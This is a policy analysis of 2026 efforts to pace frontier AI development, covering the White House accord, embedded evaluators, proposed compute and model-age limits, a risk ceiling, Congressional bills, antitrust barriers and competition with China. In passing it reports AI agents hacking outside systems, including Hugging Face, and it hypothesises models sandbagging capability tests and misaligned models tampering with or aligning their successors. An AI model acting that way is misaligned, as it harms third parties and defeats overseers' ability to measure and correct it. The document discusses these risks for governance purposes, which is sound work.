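1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They get offices, badges and company laptops. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
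2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law may not let competitors arrange it among themselves.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

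Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

Embedding evaluators makes companies' later promises checkable, but does not itself slow any company down. A company that agrees to train less needs to know whether its rivals are also training less, and it can't learn that from their press releases. Limits on progress would slow the companies down, and Anthropic did not adopt one by itself.

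International coordination has had one small success. While Xi Jinping was visiting Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But a week later, President Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

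### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Earlier that day, Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

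The text takes up one page and the signatures another. It sets out four layers of control but no dates. The companies agreed on dates only in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
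| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and accepted that turning the four layers into law over time might make sense.

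Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and companies face no penalty for breaking it. The accord also doesn't limit how fast they can train models. If an auditor finds that the controls on a model have failed, the board committee should see that the company repairs them, but the company can keep training in the meantime. Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump plainly did not want a limit on speed. On the day of the signing, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

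The companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI's board, for example, already had a safety committee. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, still calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

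The board committee may be the most useful of the four layers. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the people who run and check the controls report directly to independent directors, executives can't so easily ignore them. OpenAI's directors lacked that kind of information in 2023. But a committee must also be willing to act on what it learns and able to keep its decision from being reversed, which OpenAI's board could not do that year.

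On 4 October Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force started work in mid-October by telling companies to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might get into legal trouble. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to have "robust internal controls".

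### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic moved first on embedded evaluators, announcing a partnership on 18 September with Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialists will test models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

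METR sent six people to Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Redaction can remove a great deal, as it did from METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Outsiders then have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust, including any rival company trying to decide whether Anthropic has really slowed down.

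Some critics thought METR was the wrong organisation for the job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority and the bank cannot remove them.

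A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, which partly answers Gyges's argument. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and six people can't watch everything in a large AI company. Accenture could supply more staff, though it is also Anthropic's business partner. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them. More evaluators would help with the workload, but only a legal right of access would resolve Gyges's concern about authority.

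The other signatories have promised less than this. The accord requires a company to have an outside auditor or evaluator, but not to give them a desk in the building or access to the training process. Altman went further in September, when he said OpenAI would copy Anthropic's arrangement. Other organisations also want the work. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote at the end of September that it had been taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

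### Slower releases and slower development

A company can release its models more slowly without developing them more slowly. Suppose it finishes a new model every three months and releases each one two months later, then decides to be more careful and waits five months instead.

| Model | Company finishes it | Release after two months | Release after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 1 March | 1 June |
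| B | 1 April | 1 June | 1 September |
| C | 1 July | 1 September | 1 December |

Every release comes three months later than it would have, but the company still finishes a model every quarter and, after the first delay, still releases one every quarter. On 1 July its researchers have model C. The public has only model A, though it would have had B under the old schedule, so the company is two models ahead of what outsiders can examine instead of one.

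The extra three months still give testers more time to find faults, and criminals get each model later. But the company's researchers can use model C to build model D as soon as C is ready, so a longer wait before release does not slow recursive self-improvement.

Slower releases also do not protect anyone from what a model does before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might start running unsupervised inside the company, or tamper with its successor. If Apollo Research is right, Fudenberg and Koh overstate the benefit of slower releases by assuming that only deployed models are dangerous.

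OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns. The next day Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." Deciding not to train a model would slow development rather than just release. That matters more, but outsiders can't check it as easily. They would need to know what OpenAI had planned to train, how much compute it had set aside, and whether it used that compute on another model instead.

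That month Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which should relieve some of the pressure for quick results. But on the day of the accord OpenAI presented a range of products meant to let AI work more persistently and independently, and it was reportedly looking for at least $30 billion from private investors, Basu writes.

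In November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic and that the company had taken "a number of actions" as first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. He hoped to formalise these steps over time, which suggests that the company was not yet fully bound by them. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be infeasible and undesirable.

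That same month, Anthropic's leading model set its record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's best model roughly matched it, and METR found time horizons still growing rapidly. These results don't look like a slowdown, but they don't prove that Amodei has broken his word, because he had said in September that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing. His definition calls for companies to take "adequate time" over safety but includes no number that a model's release could violate. A company could therefore meet the definition while breaking records, and a company that had changed nothing could also claim to meet it.

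Better evidence has to come from inside the companies. The closest so far is METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which found progress speeding up, but it came too early to show much about the effect of the September promises. The work behind October's results had mostly begun before Amodei's essay, and the effects of a cut in research compute in September might not appear for months. If METR repeats the assessment with the same methods in the spring of 2027, the comparison will be much more informative.

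The evidence through November fits Gan's prediction that the accord would leave the race unchanged. But two months is a short trial, and the companies might have gone even faster if nobody had asked them to slow down.

### Criticism of the companies

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government if they thought AI was moving too fast. The challenge is fair, since no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model on schedule.

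Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. By October, though, he was telling his staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage. Amodei says Anthropic has done what it can alone, and that limiting speed requires the other companies to take part. Gan's model partly supports each side. In it, a company that slows down alone achieves something, but most of the benefit depends on its rivals.

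Slowing down alone would also be expensive. Basu, citing Reuters, reports that in a leaked prospectus Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic would find it hard to reach that valuation while letting competitors pull ahead. After signing the accord, Amodei talked of making sure that "we can win" the race "and win safely".

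Sacks had argued that a slower pace would let America's adversaries catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he considered harmful. After they signed an accord that set no limit on speed, he said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. His challenge is a useful test of whether the companies mean what they say, but he was not proposing a way to slow AI down.

Other critics, including Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objected to self-regulation itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents, and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that the public bears the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions,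 and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce it. Pascal's argument describes the same shared hazard as the formal models, but he also counts the losses of everyone outside the industry.

Zuckerberg answered such doubts on the day of the signing, saying the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Amodei also called it a start. His later call for legislation puts him closer to Pascal than to Trump, who opposes new federal rules. Huang denied any conflict between innovation and safety, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision the day before to hold back a model on safety grounds. The main weakness in calling the accord a start is that Congress had nothing ready to follow it. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI.

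Some people also suspect that the leading companies want to shut out smaller competitors. Amodei may have added to this suspicion when he wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The effect on competitors would depend on the rule. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 and a follower's scores 80. If a rule lets each improve by 10 per cent a year, they reach 110 and 88 after a year, and the gap grows from 20 points to 22. If the rule limits only models that score above 100, the follower can catch up.

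Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules for its own benefit, and replies that the company has argued for regulation despite such accusations. A better defence is that the accord and his own proposals are aimed at companies with frontier models, so a start-up working on smaller ones has little reason to worry. The companies just behind the leaders have more reason, because they would need much the same evaluators and internal controls as Anthropic or OpenAI and would have to pay for them out of smaller revenues.

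## Rules that would bind every company in a country

The White House accord of September 2026 set no limit on speed. A law could set one for every frontier company in the country, but its drafters would have to choose a proxy, since the pace of AI can't be measured directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026 in response to the open letter from AI companies' employees, proposes four ways to set such a limit. The group spent less than a week on them and calls them tentative.

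It would begin with the simplest rules and add harder ones as the government gained experience. Its members agree that strict limits should be in force once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would do good today.

### A temporary pause

Under a pause, companies could not improve their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Compliance would be fairly simple to audit, because any other use of the chips would break the rule.

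A company could get around a pause on training by having its models generate large amounts of training data to use when training resumes. Its engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, so the company would end the pause with more usable computing power than it had at the start.

Under a pause, a company can keep selling to customers but can't do any new training, and any chips its customers don't need sit idle. Safety experiments that need compute stop too. The law could exempt them, but auditors would then have to tell safety research from capability research, which is much harder than checking whether a chip is serving a customer. AI Futures Project therefore sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

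### Minimum shares of compute

The second proposal lets training continue on a small scale. Each company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes.

Under the rule, a company with 100 units of compute would use 70 for customers and 25 for published safety work, leaving 5 for making its models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work also yields capability gains worth another 5 units, so the company would advance as if it had spent 10 on capability research. If it used 50 units for that research before the rule, as companies do in Gan's model, its effective research compute would fall by four fifths.

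The shares are fixed, but the company keeps buying chips. This is what happens if its compute doubles every six months, which Gan also assumes:

| | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Outside customers | 70 | 140 | 280 |
| Published safety research | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Capability research | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Capability research, with gains from safety work | 10 | 20 | 40 |

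After about 14 months the company is doing as much capability research as it did before the rule, though it would be doing five times as much without the rule. A fixed share therefore slows a company most at the beginning, when its models are least dangerous. AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities as well, perhaps with an index like Epoch's, and to raise the minimums if models improve too quickly.

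Whether the company can meet the customer minimum also depends on demand. Suppose customers want only 56 units and idle chips do not count towards the total. The company can then run just 80 units, with 20 for safety and 4 for capability research, and must switch off the other 20 or cut its prices to attract more demand.

Outside auditors with extensive access would check where the compute goes. They would check only that the company had published each experiment, so they would not have to decide whether it was really about safety. A company that did capability research with this compute would pay for all of it and share the results with every competitor. But researchers may avoid testing the company's real production code if they have to publish it, which would make their work less useful. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some redactions, and would start with a minimum of about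 5 per cent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

A company could cheat on the customer share by selling inference to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The proposal therefore bars companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. A company might also train its models to do badly on capability tests, to avoid stricter minimums. Auditors could look for this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jump, or by having AI systems search the company's research records.

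### Older models for AI research

The third proposal is an alternative to the second. It would let a company use an AI in its research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since the AI finished training. This would slow recursive self-improvement directly, because a new model could not immediately help build the next one. An older model would also be less able to sabotage the research or pass its own aims to its successor. The public would probably get each model before its maker could use it for research, the reverse of the usual order.

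Anthropic adopted a much shorter version on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. How much difference does the length make? If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found, a company's research model would compare with its newest one roughly as follows:

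| Waiting period | Length of task the permitted model can do, compared with the newest |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 68% |
| 90 days | 57% |
| 9 months | 18% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because real models arrive in jumps and a time horizon does not measure research skill. Still, they suggest that a 14-day wait sets Anthropic back very little. Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

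People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose this rule than the others. If time horizons doubled only once a year, a nine-month-old model could still do tasks about 60 per cent as long as the newest model could, so the rule would do companies little harm.

The rule would be harder to enforce than its simple wording suggests. Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Without exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, the rule would deprive safety researchers of the best models too, but a company could exploit those exemptions by labeling other work as safety research. A company might also declare a model finished and then keep adjusting it for nine months, so the law would have to define when training ends.

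### A ceiling on risk

The fourth proposal limits danger directly, rather than through compute or model age, which are only rough signs of it. Several outside organisations would each get employee-level access to every frontier company and estimate the chance that the company's work in a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would combine these estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its combined estimate below a limit.

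AI Futures Project gives a risk of about 1 per cent a month as an example. It starts from the worked case that Gan borrowed for his model, in which development takes 18 months and the risk is about 40 per cent under good regulation. If three companies each run an independent risk of 1 per cent a month for 18 months, their combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent.

However, regulation is meant to make development take longer. If the same three companies took 30 months at 1 per cent a month, the total would rise to about 60 per cent. To keep it at 40 per cent, the monthly limit would have to be below 0.6 per cent. A rule that sets a monthly limit therefore also needs a limit on the total.

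Even 1 per cent is very high. AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It doubts that companies could easily get below 1 per cent during very rapid progress, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than anyone expected.

This rule has the advantage of rewarding precautions as well as delay. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing that model or by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. Neither step would give the company more freedom under a compute rule.

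A risk ceiling's main weakness is that it relies on assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and an outsider would struggle to prove that an assessor had given in to this pressure. An official could also use a high estimate to punish a company the government disliked, which is a serious concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Compute shares apply equally to everyone, and a false report about them is easier to expose. A risk ceiling would also take longer to prepare than any of the other rules.

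### What two companies and a think tank propose

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. His position had changed since June, when he compared AI models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe one. He thought then that stronger measures might become necessary but did not want to go that far before the evidence supported it.

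By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model in the first place. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as close to a licence to train and the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei had also considered limiting research compute, but he now prefers to block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. He reasons that companies would then gain by making models safer, which is similar to the case for a risk ceiling.

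OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, would give the government much less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

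The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes 23 recommendations, most of which prepare for a slowdown without ordering one. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. It would encourage companies that began such research to move chips and staff to safety research, defence or serving customers.

| | Amodei, November | OpenAI, June | IFP |
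|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | An agency or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | CAISI before release, plus yearly private audits | CAISI, with at least $84 million a year and staff inside companies |
| Power to stop a model | Both release and training | None | None proposed yet |
| Limit on pace | Waiting periods and capability thresholds | None; measure automated research first | Thresholds ready for later use |

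OpenAI's blueprint requires companies to report serious incidents involving "deployed models". This would cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models only if "deployed" includes use inside the company. The blueprint also calls for regular outside assessments of powerful internal models.

OpenAI has since moved towards limits. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh notes that they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement.

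The two companies also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI wants it to, which would give companies one set of rules. Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. States could then make up for a weak federal law, but companies might face several different tests for the same model.

IFP would put more effort into finding out whether a slowdown is needed. Among other things, it wants companies to disclose how they divide their compute and how often a person reviews the work they give to AI. It fears that a government with no plan would react to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres. That is a good argument for preparation, but the thresholds IFP recommends would not restrain anyone until an official or a legislature decided to apply them.

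### The law so far

American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety, but the main ones require developers to disclose information rather than slow down. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

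New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original text would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban. Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in 2026.

These laws let a company train models as fast as it likes, as long as it follows its own published framework. They also don't require companies to disclose some events that a regulator would want to know about. For example, IFP says neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

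Congress came closer to stronger rules in September 2026. Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

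That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Earlier that month, the Senate had blocked a similar request from John Kennedy, a Republican, for his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). One senator can defeat such a request, so these failures do not show how a majority would have voted.

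A July bill from Warner (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to do tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, whereas SB 53 uses the amount of computation in training. A compute threshold is easier to apply, but it can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute.

By early December, Congress had three stronger bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

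- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the first of these bills to deal with pace. CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into development, and keep people overseeing the work.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
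- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers.

The SAFE AI Act is worded broadly enough for CAISI to set minimum compute shares or ban the use of the newest models for research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and at the rate METR measured, models would by then be handling tasks 32 times as long. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately.

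Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. To enact new federal rules on AI, which Trump has opposed, they would still need his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Why rivals may not simply agree

Companies could act sooner than Congress by agreeing to slow down, but the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge many of these by weighing the harm to competition against any gains for it, but they condemn others without a detailed inquiry, including plain agreements between competitors to produce less. An agreement among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to train fewer or weaker models could fall into the second group, because their customers would have less to choose from. Companies that break the law risk large fines and private lawsuits for triple damages, and their executives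 can go to prison.

Under US antitrust law, a good motive is unlikely to excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

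Governments have also treated agreements to slow a technology as restraints of trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and settled the case that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A judge might view an agreement between AI companies more favorably because it would hold back something that might endanger the public rather than something that protects it, but after the engineers' case companies can't count on that.

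The Sherman Act covers agreements, so one company can legally slow down alone, and a rival that notices can do the same. But a public offer to slow down together can be risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos were much vaguer, but consumers have already sued over an alleged pact to slow down.

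Competitors can still cooperate on safety in several ways:

- They can share information about attacks and faults. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets AI companies share safety information.
- They can do joint research and write technical standards. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of such projects, and companies that register them avoid triple damages. The protection generally doesn't cover promises to limit a member's other research, so it would not shelter a slowdown.
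- They can lobby together for a law that binds them all, even one that reduces competition.

OpenAI's blueprint asks for "legal certainty" for work including shared testing methods and lessons from incidents, but not for permission to agree on a pace of AI development.

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. If the department approves, it writes a letter stating that it does not currently intend to sue. That would help with a modest plan, such as a common testing period before release. But the letter doesn't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or judges, and the department can change its mind. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force that meets the companies, which may make a federal case less likely but doesn't protect them from lawsuits by their customers.

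An exemption passed by Congress could stop those lawsuits too. Congress could model it on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, supervise their meetings, and give them a defence against competition claims over what they do under the agreement. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid pandemic. These agreements are usually meant to secure more of something the country needs, so the Act would be poorly suited to an agreement to develop less AI without new legislation.

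Companies could also use any exemption to hide ordinary collusion. Executives who meet to discuss the size of training runs could easily move on to prices or pay. Congress could reduce this risk by naming the permitted subjects, requiring an official to attend and setting an expiry date. Even then, an exemption would only allow the companies to agree on a limit, not require them to. A law that sets the limit itself avoids most of the problem, because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other.

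### Whether China would catch up

IFP warns that rules enforced only in the United States may put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies paused. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods.

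If a six-month lead takes a year to close, as it does by those figures, Chinese companies must be advancing at half their normal speed once they have nothing new to copy. That may double the time available, but a two-month lead, which is the low end of other estimates, would still last only four months.

The risk of theft strengthens the case for limits. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government, so if they rush to finish a model, China could steal it soon afterwards. If they slowed their research, sped up their security work and used the time well, they might end up with a larger lead in the most dangerous capabilities. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and that Amodei says it used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its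 own systems. This suggests that a delay can help and that there was a lot to fix.

AI Futures Project adds that China may also choose to slow down, and that American companies could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The second point assumes the government would notice in time. IFP wants intelligence agencies to follow Chinese AI much more closely. That would help, but the missile gap shows how easily people who want to go faster can overstate a rival's progress.

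A domestic rule can therefore provide perhaps a year of extra time, by AI Futures Project's estimate, while an agreement with China could provide several. IFP would try to lengthen the American lead in the meantime by tightening export controls on chips and making it harder to copy American models. This would give a domestic rule more time to work, though it might make China less willing to join an agreement.

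### Whether rules protect the leaders

Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was also preparing to go public and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, though he grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Binding rules answer Karpf's objection to self-regulation only if someone other than the leading companies writes them.

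Rules can unintentionally favour large companies. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with $500 million spends 10 per cent. OpenAI says it wants to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", and IFP lists the concentration of power in a few companies among the dangers to avoid. Most of the proposals deal with this problem by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does from its main duties. But an exemption based on revenue can also cover a company that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing.

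The choice of rule matters as much as the exemptions. Under the 70 per cent minimum for outside customers, a new company with no product would have no customers, so it could not legally train its first model without special treatment. Established companies would meet the requirement without changing what they do.

A ban on using recent models for AI research would help newcomers. The leader could no longer use its best unreleased model to pull further ahead, and would have to use one at least nine months old. By then it would probably be selling that model to the public, so a start-up could use it too if the leader's terms allowed it.
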